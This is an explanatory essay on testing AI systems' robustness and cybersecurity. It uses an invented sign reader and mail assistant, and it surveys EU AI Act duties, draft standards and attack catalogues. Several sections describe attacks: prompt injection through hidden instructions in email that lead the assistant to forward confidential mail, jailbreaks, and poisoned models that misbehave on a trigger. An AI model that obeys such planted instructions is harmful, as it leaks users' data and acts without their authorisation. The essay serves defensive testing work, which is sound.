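# Testing how an AI system withstands outside influences: robustness and cybersecurity

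## What it means to test outside influences on an AI system

Robustness and cybersecurity testing examines how an AI system behaves under outside influences, whether accidental or deliberate. Robustness is the ability to keep acceptable performance when inputs or operating conditions change. Cybersecurity is the protection of a system's integrity, confidentiality and availability. Engineers tested control systems and computer networks for both long before machine learning, and much of the vocabulary comes from that work. AI adds a difficulty because nobody writes out the rules a trained model uses to make decisions. Testers cannot tell from the code which inputs will make the model fail, so they have to find out by trying.

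The two example systems described here and their figures are invented. The sign reader is a camera system in a car that recognises speed-limit signs. It identifies the correct limit in 98.0% of clean images, meaning sharp daylight pictures of undamaged signs. The mail assistant uses a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text. It reads a person's incoming mail and can send replies. It completes 180 (90%) of 200 ordinary tasks, such as summarising a thread or confirming a meeting.

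The model is the trained component that turns an input into an output, such as an image of a road sign into a speed limit or an email into a reply. The system is the model together with everything that feeds it or acts on its output, such as the camera, the mail server, the permission to send emails and any check that can stop a bad result. A tester has to say which of the two is under test, because that determines which influences count as outside. A worn camera lens, for example, is an outside influence on the model but part of the sign-reading system.

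### Two directions of effect

An AI system and its surroundings affect each other. Performance measures what the system does for its users, so it concerns the system's effect on its surroundings, as does any harm the system causes. Robustness and cybersecurity concern how the surroundings affect the system.

Engineers have long used this difference of direction to distinguish safety from security. *Towards Experimental Assessment of Security Threats in Protecting the Critical Infrastructure* (Zalewski, Drager and colleagues, 2012) adopts two definitions that Nordland published in 2007. A system is safe if it cannot affect its environment in an undesired way, and secure if its environment cannot affect it in an undesired way. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (Zhao, 2026) uses the same contrast to argue that Chinese engineers, who now use one word, *anquan*, for both properties, need two. Zhao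 describes the contrast as a concise view, not a complete definition.

Distinguishing safety from security by the direction of the effect is incomplete, because many people distinguish them by intent instead, with safety covering accidents and security covering malice. Fog, for example, is a security matter by direction because it acts on the sign reader from outside, but a safety matter by intent because nobody means any harm by it. Zhao's own comparison of risk sources puts environmental disturbances under safety. The founding text, a 1992 paper by Burns, McDermid and Dobson on the meaning of the two words, can be read both ways. Zalewski and colleagues find in it an early account of a system and its environment, while Karanikas (2018) describes it as a classification by intent.

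### The SEMA framework

Piètre-Cambacédès and Chaudet (2010), in *The SEMA referential framework*, set out to clear up this confusion. They reviewed the existing definitions, identified the main distinctions and mapped the usage of three sectors onto them: the power grid, nuclear power generation, and telecommunications and data networks. The mapping revealed inconsistencies and overlaps between the sectors. Karanikas spells out SEMA as System-Environment-Malicious-Accident. The name combines the framework's two distinctions, system versus environment and malicious versus accidental, which together give four categories for tests of an AI system.

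| | Accidental | Malicious |
|---|---|---|
| **Surroundings affect the system** | Fog hides a sign from the sign reader (robustness) | Someone alters a sign so that the reader gets it wrong, or hides instructions in a mail (adversarial robustness, cybersecurity) |
| **System affects its surroundings** | The sign reader misreads a clear sign and the car goes too fast (performance, safety) | A fraudster has the mail assistant write false invoices (misuse) |

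The tests that matter here are in the upper row. Robustness covers both cells in that row, and "adversarial robustness" refers to cases where somebody makes the change on purpose. Cybersecurity falls mainly in the malicious cell, and Article 15 of the EU AI Act also ties it to deliberate interference. The two overlap in the malicious cell. For example, a deliberately altered road sign is a robustness problem for the people who train a car's model and a security problem for the people who defend the car.

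The difference between accidental and deliberate influences matters more for testing than for designing safeguards. A misread sign has the same consequences whether mud or a vandal caused it, and one safeguard, such as a comparison with the speed limits on a stored map, might catch both. But a tester can estimate the effect of accidents from a fair sample of conditions, while deliberate influences require a search for the worst case, because an attacker looks for the system's weak spots. Suppose that one variant of a sign in 10,000 fools the system. In ordinary traffic, that error barely affects the average. An attacker who tries 10,000 random variants has about a 63% chance of finding at least one that works, and can then use it repeatedly. An attacker who knows something about the model needs fewer tries.

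### Terms for what can go wrong

A disturbance is a change to the input or the surroundings that nobody designed to cause an error, such as fog, glare or a worn sensor. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a system receives in use and the data that trained the model. The two often occur together, but not always. Fog is a disturbance but hardly a shift if the training pictures included plenty of it. If a country redesigns its road signs, there is a shift for a system trained on the old ones, even in clear weather. An adversarial example is an input that somebody has deliberately altered to make the model give a wrong output.

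Security has its own three terms. Ruault, Kolski and colleagues (2016), in *Résilience intégrée de la sécurité et de la sûreté des systèmes*, define them for information systems in general, and the definitions fit the mail assistant without much adjustment:

- Confidentiality: nobody can get at information without authorisation. The assistant fails here if a stranger's mail induces it to reveal the contents of another.
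- Integrity: nobody can improperly change information or the way the system processes it. The assistant fails here if a stranger's mail changes what it does on its user's behalf.
- Availability: authorised people can always reach the information and the processing. The assistant fails here if a flood of long mails leaves it unable to answer.

A leak of confidential information is also a failure to withstand outside influence. Someone outside sends a request, and the system gives way and reveals information it should have protected. Testers can miss this because the information travels outward.

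Not all three terms presuppose an attacker. The software-quality standard *ISO 25010* defines integrity as protection against unauthorised change or deletion, whether through malicious action or computer error. A model file therefore loses its integrity whether a failing disk garbles it or an intruder rewrites it. A checksum, a short number computed from the file's contents, would reveal the accidental damage, but it reveals tampering only if the intruder cannot also replace the checksum.

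### Why the baseline comes first

*Critical System Properties* (Rushby, 1994) calls any departure from the service required of a system a failure. Before disturbing a system, the tester measures how well it does its task under ordinary conditions. This measurement, called the baseline performance, gives the tester something to compare later results against.

Suppose the sign reader gets 93% of signs right in fog. Its baseline is 98.0%, so fog has lowered its accuracy by five percentage points. If the baseline were also 93%, fog would not have lowered accuracy, and the developer should look for the problem in the model or its training data. The baseline is also a ceiling on robust accuracy, which is the share of test inputs that the system still handles correctly under every attack within set limits. If leaving the image unchanged counts as a permitted attack, robust accuracy cannot exceed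 98.0% on the same images, because the reader already gets the other 2.0% wrong without any attack.

A missing baseline is a bigger problem with the mail assistant. A version that completes 20% of its ordinary tasks will probably also fail at most of what an attacker asks of it, so it will look secure. A version that refuses every request would resist every attack but be useless. An attack result therefore means little unless the tester also reports the share of ordinary tasks that the same assistant completes.

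The design requirements for security and ordinary service can also conflict. Ruault and colleagues repeat an example from Piètre-Cambacédès in which a building's doors should stay open after an accident so that people can get out, but stay shut during an intrusion. Similarly, a rule that blocks the mail assistant from replying to any unknown address would stop some attacks, but would also stop the user from answering a new customer. After adding such a rule, the developer has to measure the baseline again, because the old 90% was measured without it.

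A baseline is an estimate. If the mail assistant succeeds at 180 of 200 tasks, a standard 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 85% to 93%, provided the tasks are a fair sample of its work. A later score of 88% under some disturbance might therefore be due to chance. Running the same tasks with and without the disturbance reduces this uncertainty, because the tester can see which tasks changed from success to failure.

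Inward tests also rely on an outward measurement for a more general reason. Zalewski and colleagues point out that engineers usually design to requirements about what a system shall do, whereas safety and security requirements specify what must not happen. A tester can show directly that the assistant confirmed a meeting, but cannot show that no mail will ever make it leak a password, because that would require sending every possible mail. Testers can quantify part of this open-ended requirement by measuring the loss from a baseline under a stated influence.

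### Where an influence can enter

Outside influences reach an AI system at four points, and some of them do so long before anyone uses it.

The earliest point of entry is the training data. Workers may accidentally mislabel some pictures, or somebody may deliberately plant misleading ones, which is called poisoning. The next is the model file. Many developers start from a model that another organisation has trained and published, and anyone who can alter the file before it reaches them can change how the system behaves. Anyone who can copy the file also obtains the model. Live inputs are the most obvious point of entry, such as camera images for the sign reader and incoming mail for the assistant. The last is the surrounding software, which stores the data, delivers updates and carries out the model's decisions.

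Zhao gives an example of an attack through the software. The developer of an automated vehicle claims to have a mitigation for every hazardous scenario anyone has identified. An attacker then gets past the signature check on remote updates and installs one that changes a threshold in the vehicle's perception system. This invalidates the safety claim, even though the attacker hasn't altered any road signs or training pictures. Zhao worries that reviewers who treat the whole matter as "safety" may check only whether the list of hazards is complete, without asking for evidence about the signature check.

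Zalewski and colleagues make a similar observation about industrial controllers. A controller is connected to the machinery it steers, its operator, the network and a database, and all of these connections are open to threats. They suggest treating a threat as control engineers treat a disturbance, as an outside influence that the controller has to respond to without failing. The analogy is useful for designing tests because the same procedure works for both. The tester applies the influence at a known point and records how much the behaviour changes. The analogy is limited, as already noted, because an attacker chooses where to apply the influence.

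An outside influence can enter a system long before it causes a visible failure. Rushby (1994) distinguishes a fault, which is the underlying cause, from an error, which is the resulting damage to the system's internal state, and a failure, which is the wrong behaviour that people outside can see. An error may stay hidden through many steps. This scheme describes a poisoned model fairly well. Somebody tampers with the training data, training stores the effect in the model's parameters, and the model behaves normally until an input contains a particular trigger, perhaps months later. A tester who watches only the live inputs would blame the input that triggered the failure. Each point of entry therefore needs its own tests, and a good baseline result is no evidence that the training data and model files are clean.

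### Cases that cross the line

Some events combine an inward influence on the system with outward harm to others. Suppose a stranger sends the mail assistant a message with hidden instructions, an attack known as prompt injection, and the assistant forwards confidential mail or sends fraudulent requests to everyone in the address book. Zhao mentions similar cases in older systems, such as cyberattacks that make a train's brakes fail or a medical device give the wrong dose. It makes sense to test the two steps separately. An inward test measures how often hidden text changes what the assistant does. How low that rate has to be depends on what the assistant could then do to others, which depends on its permissions. A rate that would be unacceptable in an assistant that sends replies may be acceptable in one that can only draft them.

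Jailbreaks are harder to classify. A jailbreak is a user's input that makes a model produce what its developer trained it to refuse. The user is allowed to type into the system, so "unauthorised access" is a poor description, and from the user's point of view the service has worked. It is still a failure by Rushby's definition, as long as the required service includes the refusal. It also fits the old definition by Burns, McDermid and Dobson, as reported by Zalewski and colleagues, in which the failure of a security-critical system may enable other people to harm us or make it easier for them to do so. Testing whether the refusal holds under pressure therefore shows how well the system withstands outside influence. Finding out how much the answer would help a criminal concerns the system's effect on the outside world, and requires a different test with different experts.

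The distinction is hardest to apply to a recommender system. It suggests videos, people watch them, and the system learns from their viewing what to suggest next. After some months its inputs have shifted, partly because of its own suggestions. Such feedback is normal in a control loop, but it means that what counts as "outside" depends on the period of time the tester chooses. In a test lasting a day, the tester can keep the model fixed, vary its inputs and treat the result as an ordinary inward test, but a test lasting a year has to include the feedback. The tester can show a small random group of viewers suggestions that the system did not choose. The difference between this group and other viewers indicates how much of the shift the recommender caused. Fake accounts that click to promote a video are simpler to classify because they are a deliberate influence from outside.

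Tests of an AI system's hacking ability measure what it could do to other people's computers, which is the outward direction. An evaluator gives the model a practice network or a piece of flawed software and counts how many break-ins it manages. These tests are easy to mistake for tests of the system's own security, and institutional names can add to the confusion. The British government's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, a change that, in Zhao's account, put national security and criminal misuse at the centre of its mission. Misuse of a model against others belongs in the lower row of the table. A model's hacking ability and its resistance to manipulation do not predict each other, so a skilled hacker may still obey any instruction that a stranger hides in an email. The two matter together once somebody hijacks the system, because the attacker can then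 use the model's skills.

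## What laws and standards require

In the European Union, the duty to make an AI system withstand outside influences comes mainly from Article 15 of the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689. Article 15 covers only high-risk systems and binds the provider, meaning whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it under their own name. A system can be high-risk because it is a product that EU safety law already regulates, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one (Annex I of the Act). It can also be high-risk because it is used in a sensitive area such as employment, education or law enforcement (Annex III).

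Neither of the two invented example systems clearly falls under Article 15. It could apply to the mail assistant only if somebody uses the assistant for a purpose listed in Annex III, such as sorting job applications. Cars have their own approval law, and the Act leaves the requirements to be taken up in later rules under that law. A sign reader that only shows the speed limit to the driver may not count as a safety component, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the Act, excludes systems intended solely for user assistance. The developers of both systems can still use Article 15 as a checklist.

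### Article 15, paragraph by paragraph

Paragraph 1 requires the system to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in all three throughout its lifecycle. Under paragraph 2, the Commission must encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. Paragraph 3 requires the provider to declare the system's accuracy in the instructions for use. The article sets no numerical threshold.

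Under the robustness requirement in paragraph 4, a high-risk system must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults or inconsistencies within it or in its environment, particularly those arising from its contact with people and other systems. For the sign reader, these would include a worn lens, fog, or a stored map with an outdated limit. Providers must take technical and organisational measures, and they may use redundancy, such as a back-up system. If a system keeps learning in use, its provider must also eliminate or reduce the risk that biased outputs return as inputs, as can happen with a recommender.

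Paragraph 5 covers deliberate interference, requiring systems to be resilient against "attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use ..." by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, the provider's technical solutions must deal with data poisoning, model poisoning (tampering with pre-trained components), adversarial examples, confidentiality attacks (which extract information about the training data or the model) and "model flaws". Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) point out in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* that the last term has no established meaning in machine learning, and suggest reading it as any flaw that lets somebody exploit a weakness specific to AI.

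The list does not include prompt injection, but it is not exhaustive, and a stranger who hides instructions in an email is clearly an unauthorised third party trying to alter the assistant's outputs. Jailbreaks fit the wording less well because they come from an authorised user, but Nolte and colleagues place them closer to cybersecurity than to robustness.

The system must be as resilient as possible under the robustness paragraph, but only resilient under the cybersecurity paragraph. Nolte and colleagues read this as a slightly stricter duty for robustness, perhaps because providers have more control over faults than over attackers. That explanation fits software bugs better than conditions such as fog, which providers cannot control. Under Article 8, providers must consider the system's intended purpose and the state of the art for both requirements, and Article 9 allows some risk to remain.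 A tester therefore does not have to show that nothing can go wrong, but the provider must justify the remaining risk.

### General-purpose models with systemic risk

Article 55 instead applies to general-purpose models, such as the language model inside the mail assistant. It covers only those with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Providers of these models must evaluate them (including by adversarial testing), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection". The accompanying recital, which explains the article but is not binding, mentions model theft, accidental leaks and the circumvention of safety measures.

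Nolte and colleagues found no matching robustness requirement in Article 55. The provider of a large language model must protect it from theft, but the article does not require the model to handle misspelt input or a change in the kind of text it receives. If a company builds the model into a high-risk system, Article 15 applies to that system, so the system's provider must deal with such disturbances, even though it may have no access to the model's parameters or training data.

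The Act also does not specify how to carry out the adversarial testing. In November 2026, ITPro's *Capgemini to lead EU consortium for AI safety and cyber risk assessment* reported that the Commission's AI Office had chosen a consortium to standardise such tests for advanced models. Much of the consortium's work concerns what models can do to other systems, such as find software vulnerabilities or orchestrate cyberattacks. The mail assistant's developer will not learn from these results how well the model resists a hostile email.

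### When the duties apply

The Act originally set August 2026 as the starting date for most high-risk duties. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed them, citing late standards and delays in setting up national authorities and conformity assessment. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products under Annex I. According to Politis' *Σε πλήρη εφαρμογή η Πράξη της ΕΕ για την ΤΝ*, a Cypriot news report on a European Parliament research note, all the high-risk rules will apply by August 2028. The duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025.

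### What the wording leaves open

Nolte and colleagues identify four problems in Article 15 that affect how to test for compliance. They draw on the text of the Act, its drafting history and the technical literature. They could not check their analysis against enforcement cases because the duties did not yet apply.

The AI Act assigns accidental causes of failure to robustness and deliberate ones to cybersecurity, but the EU's Cybersecurity Act of 2019 puts both under cybersecurity. A failing disk that garbles a model file is therefore a robustness problem under the AI Act and a cybersecurity problem under the Cybersecurity Act. This matters because a certificate under the Cybersecurity Act can serve as proof of compliance with the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act, to the extent that it covers them. A provider with such a certificate has to check which causes of failure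 the certifier examined.

Another difficulty is that Article 15 regulates systems, while researchers mostly test models. A published robustness score for an image classifier doesn't cover the camera, the map comparison or the software that acts on the result. Nolte and colleagues argue that the provider must assess each component and then combine the results. Combining them is the harder step because the components may not fail independently. If a sign reader's model and its map check each catch 90% of altered signs, together they would catch 99% if their failures were independent, but the figure could be much lower if both rely on the same faulty position signal. A test of the whole system would reveal that lower figure.

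The Act also leaves the role of accuracy open. Researchers usually measure robustness as a loss of accuracy from the baseline, so the result depends on the accuracy metric they choose. Suppose the sign reader's test set holds 1,000 images, 900 of common speed limits and 100 of a rare one. On clean images, the reader gets 884 of the common signs and 96 of the rare ones right, for an overall accuracy of 98.0%. In fog, it still gets 884 common signs right but only 46 rare ones, so overall accuracy falls five percentage points to 93.0%. If the tester instead averages the two groups' accuracy rates, the score falls 25 points, from about 97% to 72%. A provider who may choose the metric after the test can make the system look far more robust than it is. Nolte and colleagues call for research into this "robustness hacking", which they compare to the selective use of fairness metrics.

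The Act does not define "consistent" performance or "lifecycle". Nolte and colleagues suggest that low variance over time could indicate consistency, but this seems only partly right. A system that reads 70% of signs correctly every month has no variance but performs worse than one that improves steadily from 93% to 98%. A tester therefore needs a minimum level of performance as well as a limit on fluctuation. "Lifecycle" may mean the period of use or everything from design to decommissioning. On the broader reading, providers have to consider robustness during design, though the Act does not apply to testing before a system reaches the market unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions.

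### The draft cybersecurity standard

Technical standards should settle many of these questions. The European Commission has asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, to write them. If the Commission accepts a finished standard and publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, the standard becomes "harmonised". Following it is voluntary, but a provider who does so benefits from a presumption of conformity, which the Commission says means that authorities have to disprove compliance.

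The draft standard for cybersecurity, prEN 18282 (CEN-CENELEC, *Artificial intelligence*, 2026), supports paragraph 5 of Article 15. It covers only weaknesses specific to AI, leaving conventional cybersecurity to other standards. Nolte and colleagues propose distinguishing the two by replacing the AI model with fixed rules written by people and checking whether the weakness disappears. Hidden instructions in an email would probably have no effect on a program that files mail by sender, so that weakness is specific to AI. A stolen password for the mail server is a conventional weakness because it would work equally well against either version.

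Under the draft, the provider describes the system's circumstances, identifies vulnerabilities and threats, determines the risks, chooses measures and then tests them. The table of contents for DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the German standards institute's edition, shows five kinds of test in clause 11. The right-hand column below applies them to the two invented systems.

| Clause | Kind of test | What it could mean in practice |
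|---|---|---|
| 11.4 | Poisoning resistance | Add wrongly labelled signs to a copy of the training data and see what the reader learns |
| 11.5 | Adversarial | Alter pictures of signs within a stated limit and count the errors |
| 11.6 | Confidentiality | Try to recover training text from the mail assistant's answers |
| 11.7 | Model or algorithm exploitation | Look for a flaw in the model that an outsider could use to change its decisions |
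| 11.8 | Composite and red-team | Have people play the attacker and combine several methods |

The draft has separate headings under adversarial testing for identifying the relevant attacks, designing and running the tests, and assumptions about what the attacker knows. Other headings cover the events in a system's life that trigger a test and the acceptance criteria, which are the thresholds that decide whether the system passes. These criteria take up less than a page, which leaves little room for thresholds suited to different kinds of system. Clause 12 includes documentation of the measures and tests.

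The draft also gives language models little space. Its measures for generative AI take up about a page, while most of the other attack classes get two or more. It defines direct and indirect prompt injection, but no heading in the testing clause mentions either, so the mail assistant's tester would have to fit prompt injection under adversarial, exploitation or red-team testing. The draft also leaves a gap for the sign reader. It defines an adversarial example as an input with a "small perturbation", which might not cover a large, clearly visible sticker on a sign. A careful tester would include the sticker anyway, because the draft's definition of model evasion has no such limit.

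National standards bodies could comment on the draft standard prEN 18282 from 15 May to 14 July 2026, according to the Lithuanian listing of CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). In early September, the Luxembourg government's Portail Qualité still listed it as under development. Politis reports that the other standards were still under development when the one on quality management, EN 18286:2026, came out in October. It was the first to give a presumption of conformity under the AI Act, according to Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026). It covers the provider's management system under Article 17, so following it gives no presumption that the AI system itself withstands an attack or conditions such as fog.

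CEN and CENELEC may speed up some of the delayed standards by skipping the final vote after a positive enquiry and dealing with the comments in the next version, according to their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*. If prEN 18282 takes that route, a known weakness in its tests could stay in the first edition. The law firm CMS reports that several members of the technical committee warned that the acceleration could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences. In November, the European Ombudsman also requested more openness about how these standards are developed, in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

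### Robustness has a later start

Work on robustness is further behind. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* entry for the earlier project still shows the plan of May 2025, in which accuracy and robustness shared Part 2 of a standard called prEN 18229. Part 2 now covers transparency, accuracy has become Part 4, and robustness is a separate project, Part 5 (prEN 18229-5). DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* entry for Part 5 gives a start date of 4 August 2026 and lists no draft.

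The cybersecurity project started in October 2024 and reached public enquiry about nineteen months later. At the same pace, the robustness draft would reach that stage in March 2028, after the first high-risk duties apply. The drafters may well be faster because they can reuse material from the old Part 2. Even so, providers of Annex III systems would do better to record now which disturbances they test against and why than to wait.

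### Other standards and guides

The most useful international series on methods is ISO/IEC 24029, which covers the robustness of neural networks, the kind of model behind both examples. Part 1 gives an overview of existing methods. Genorma's catalogue entry *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2023) records that CEN and CENELEC adopted it in December 2023. Part 2 helps a tester select and apply formal methods, which prove mathematically that a property holds for a whole range of inputs. Part 3 does the same for statistical methods and was still a draft in May 2026. According to ISO, its contents include choosing representative datasets, assessing the response to a particular perturbation and measuring adversarial robustness. All three parts are about neural networks, so a tester who follows them still has to test the rest of the system.

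ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, finished its own security standard, EN 304 223, earlier. It sets out 13 principles for systems with deep neural networks, including generative AI, according to Help Net Security's *A new European standard outlines security requirements for AI* (2026). The principles run from secure design to the end of a system's life. The standard builds on a British government code of practice, under which developers should test models and systems before release and operators should test them again before deployment. A separate document on assessing conformity was still being prepared when techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* appeared. Although EN 304 223 is a European Standard, it is not a harmonised standard under the AI Act and gives no presumption of conformity.

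Providers who have to prepare before the European standard exists can use a non-binding guide to the robustness requirement from Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, in which it asks organisations to evaluate and document a system's security and resilience, and to record how far its performance holds outside the conditions in which it was developed. NIST also publishes a separate taxonomy of attacks, which organisations can use to decide which ones to consider.

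### Can one standard serve every sector?

prEN 18282 is not specific to any sector, as DIN describes it, and StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* entry for the accuracy part uses almost the same words. There are good reasons for this. Poisoning works in much the same way on a medical image classifier as on a sign reader, and a company that sells one model to hospitals and banks would rather follow one procedure than two. Separate standards for each sector would also take longer to write, and the general ones are already late.

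The argument against a single standard is based on Article 15, which ties the required level of robustness and cybersecurity to a system's purpose and risks. Misreading a scan has different consequences from wrongly ranking a job applicant, and the likely disturbances and attackers also differ. The draft partly accommodates these differences. It notes that techniques are not equally mature or available for every type of system and context, and it allows providers to use alternative measures if they justify them in the technical documentation. This flexibility makes the standard usable in more places, but two compliant systems may have passed very different tests.

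Much of the disagreement is about thresholds. A general standard can require the provider to set an acceptance criterion before the test and justify it, but it cannot sensibly set one error rate for scanners, credit scores and border checks. If the choice is left entirely to the provider, however, a system tested against a lenient threshold could receive the same presumption of conformity as one tested against a strict threshold. Sector rules could set these thresholds, and Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 leaves some room for them by allowing the Commission to limit particular AI Act requirements where the law for certain products, such as medical devices, already gives equivalent protection. The European committee is also dividing some of the work by technology, with a separate draft, prEN 18281, on evaluating the accuracy of computer vision systems.

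## Stating what the system must withstand

Before anyone can test whether a system is "robust and secure", the tester has to turn the phrase into claims. A claim is a testable statement of what the system keeps doing, under which influences, to what level and with what confidence. The phrase itself does not specify the conditions or the performance that would be good enough, and neither does Article 15 of the AI Act.

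### Robustness of what, and to what

A European standard on neural networks describes robustness as maintaining performance under any circumstances, which no system can do. In *Lost in Vagueness* (2025), Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues consider such definitions too abstract to use. They suggest specifying which aspect of performance must stay stable ("robustness of what") and which changes the system must withstand ("robustness to what").

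The aspect of performance that matters most depends on which errors do the most harm. A filter that selects safe videos for children should let very few harmful ones through, even if it also rejects many harmless ones. A shop trying to detect shoplifters may accept false alarms to miss fewer thieves. For the sign reader, mistaking a 50 for an 80 is more dangerous than the reverse. The developer also has to decide whether a blank display counts as an error.

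The changes need to be just as specific. Tamponi and colleagues reject "robust to dissimilar inputs" as a goal, because a model may cope well with new data from its own field but fail completely on data from another. They name three drivers that determine which changes are relevant:

- The use case covers the task and the place where the system does it. A sign reader for Norway has to cope with snow.
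- The data determine what a change looks like. Images suffer from blur, noise and weather, while text suffers from typing errors, substituted words and changes of style. Gaps in the training data matter too: if all the training pictures come from dry days, rain belongs near the top of the list.
- The model has weaknesses of its own, such as a language model's tendency to follow instructions hidden in an email.

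Tamponi and colleagues illustrate this with two published studies of neural networks that detect disease in medical images. One study tested a kidney cancer classifier against six kinds of deliberate attack, each at three strengths. The other trained a tuberculosis classifier on chest X-rays from a Chinese hospital and tested it on American ones. Tamponi and colleagues conclude that even similar systems can need very different tests. A tester who copies an earlier study can easily miss something. For example, distribution shift could affect the kidney classifier too, because its training and test images also came from different sources.

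Both studies measured robustness as the change in AUROC, which summarizes how well a model separates diseased from healthy cases across all possible cut-offs. A hospital uses only one cut-off. If a new scanner lowers every patient's score by the same amount, the AUROC does not change, but the hospital misses more cases. The metric must therefore match how people use the output.

### The parts of a claim

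A complete claim has seven parts. The table shows them for the sign reader in heavy rain, with illustrative figures.

| Part | What to specify | The sign reader's claim |
|---|---|---|
| Object tested | The version, and whether the test covers the model or the system | The complete sign reader, including camera, windscreen, wipers and display |
| Behaviour to keep | What the system must still do | Display the correct limit before the car passes the sign |
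| Disturbance or attacker | The influence | Natural rain |
| Limits | How strong the influence may be, and under which other conditions | 10 to 50 mm of rain an hour, daylight, undamaged signs |
| Metric | What the tester counts | Share of signs displayed correctly, with a blank display counted as an error |
| Threshold | The lowest acceptable result | 92% |
| Confidence | How sure the tester must be that the true value meets the threshold | 95% |

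The sign reader's baseline of 98.0% was measured on clean images, but this claim is about signs that a car passes. The tester therefore has to measure a new baseline on the road in dry weather before working out how much the rain reduces accuracy.

The threshold in the table is a fixed minimum. A developer could instead limit the drop from the baseline, for example to six percentage points. If a later version had a baseline of only 95%, a result of 89% in the rain would pass under that rule but fall short of the 92% minimum. A fixed minimum protects the driver better, but measuring the drop is more useful for diagnosis because it shows how much of the error comes from the rain.

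The consequences of errors can justify the figure of 92%. Suppose a car passes 10,000 signs a year, 500 of them in heavy rain. At 92%, the sign reader gets 40 of those wrong. If it is right 98% of the time in all other conditions, it gets another 190 wrong, so heavy rain causes about a sixth of all errors. That many errors in heavy rain may be acceptable for a display that the driver can ignore, but not for a system that controls the car's speed.

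### Listing the disturbances

A list of disturbances should start from the conditions in which the system will work. Engineers call the description of these conditions the operational design domain. Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues (2024), in *Landscape of AI safety concerns*, use one for a driverless regional train, whose track detector marks the pixels in a camera image that belong to the track. They derive six groups of conditions from it:

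- sensor noise
- difficult lighting
- dust, droplets or defects on the lens
- bad weather
- objects that hide part of the track
- geometrical changes to the image

For each condition, the tester assembles a set of images, mostly by altering real ones, and compares the detector's score with a threshold. The threshold depends on how likely the condition is and how serious its effects would be. The detector either meets the requirement or fails it. Schnitzer and colleagues give no thresholds or test results, so their example shows how to write such requirements but not whether a detector that meets them is safe.

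The same procedure works for the mail assistant. Its operating conditions include the languages its users write in, long threads, forwarded messages, attachments and typing errors. Its developer can count how often each occurs in the mail of a few consenting users.

Disturbances also occur together. If the tester divides each of the train's six groups of disturbances into three levels (absent, moderate and severe), there are 729 combinations. Few projects can test them all, so it makes sense to choose the combinations that occur often in practice, such as rain and droplets on the lens.

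Any such list may be incomplete. Schnitzer and colleagues therefore add a separate search for unknown conditions that weaken the detector. For the sign reader, the developer could collect misread signs from test drives and look for causes missing from the list, such as a low sun directly behind the sign.

### Finding the relevant attacks

Operating conditions are less helpful for finding attacks, because an attacker can create situations that would never arise by accident. Two public catalogues can help. One is NIST's taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), which classifies attacks by the type of system, the stage of the system's life at which they occur, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. For predictive systems such as the sign reader, the main classes are evasion (the use of adversarial examples), poisoning and privacy attacks.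 For generative systems such as the mail assistant, they include poisoning, direct prompting attacks by the user, and indirect prompt injection through material such as an email.

The other catalogue, MITRE ATLAS (2026), comes from the American research organisation MITRE and follows the steps of an attack. Version 2026.07 has 16 tactics, from reconnaissance (gathering information about the target) to impact (disrupting or manipulating the system). A tester can go through them and ask how an attacker might take each step against the mail assistant. Some of the steps, such as stealing passwords, are conventional attacks, which Vassilev and colleagues leave to other taxonomies.

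MITRE gives each technique a maturity label, which *Updates* (MITRE ATLAS, 2025) defines as the level of evidence behind the technique's use. "Feasible" means the technique has worked in a research or academic setting. The other labels are "Demonstrated" and "Realized". Users can filter the catalogue by maturity to help set priorities, according to *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026). The label is a reasonable way to order the work but a poor reason to leave an attack out, because it describes the technique in general and may lag behind what attackers are doing. MITRE now releases updates monthly, so the tester should record which version the list came from.

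### Building the threat model

The catalogues describe what attackers in general can do. A threat model states what one particular attacker wants, knows, can reach and can afford.

The tester starts with the attacker's goal, which in the mail assistant's claim is to make the assistant send a message that its user has not authorised. The NIST taxonomy lists indirect prompt injection as a threat to availability, integrity and privacy, so hostile mail could also stop the assistant from working or make it reveal information. Each of these outcomes needs its own claim, because a tester who counts only unauthorised messages would not notice that the assistant had stopped answering.

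Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows about the system. Vassilev and colleagues define a white-box attack as one in which the attacker knows everything about the system, including its training data and the model's architecture. Their definition also covers adaptive attacks, in which the attacker knows the defences. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the system but may be able to send it inputs and see the outputs. In a gray-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge, such as the model's architecture but not its parameters.

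An attacker's access is separate from their knowledge. Someone who downloads a public language model knows its parameters but cannot change the copy that runs inside the mail assistant. For predictive systems, Vassilev and colleagues distinguish six kinds of access: control over the training data, its labels, the model, the source code and the inputs in use, and the ability to send queries. MITRE ATLAS also counts access to the physical environment where the system collects its data, so a vandal who can put a sticker on a sign has some access to the sign reader.

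The budget sets the limits of the attack. For an altered road sign, it could be the share of the sign's surface the attacker may cover. For the mail assistant, it should include the number of hostile mails and the number of drafts the attacker can test beforehand. These tests are easy to overlook, but an attacker can buy a subscription to the same assistant and run them without the victim noticing.

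### The worst attacker or the likely one?

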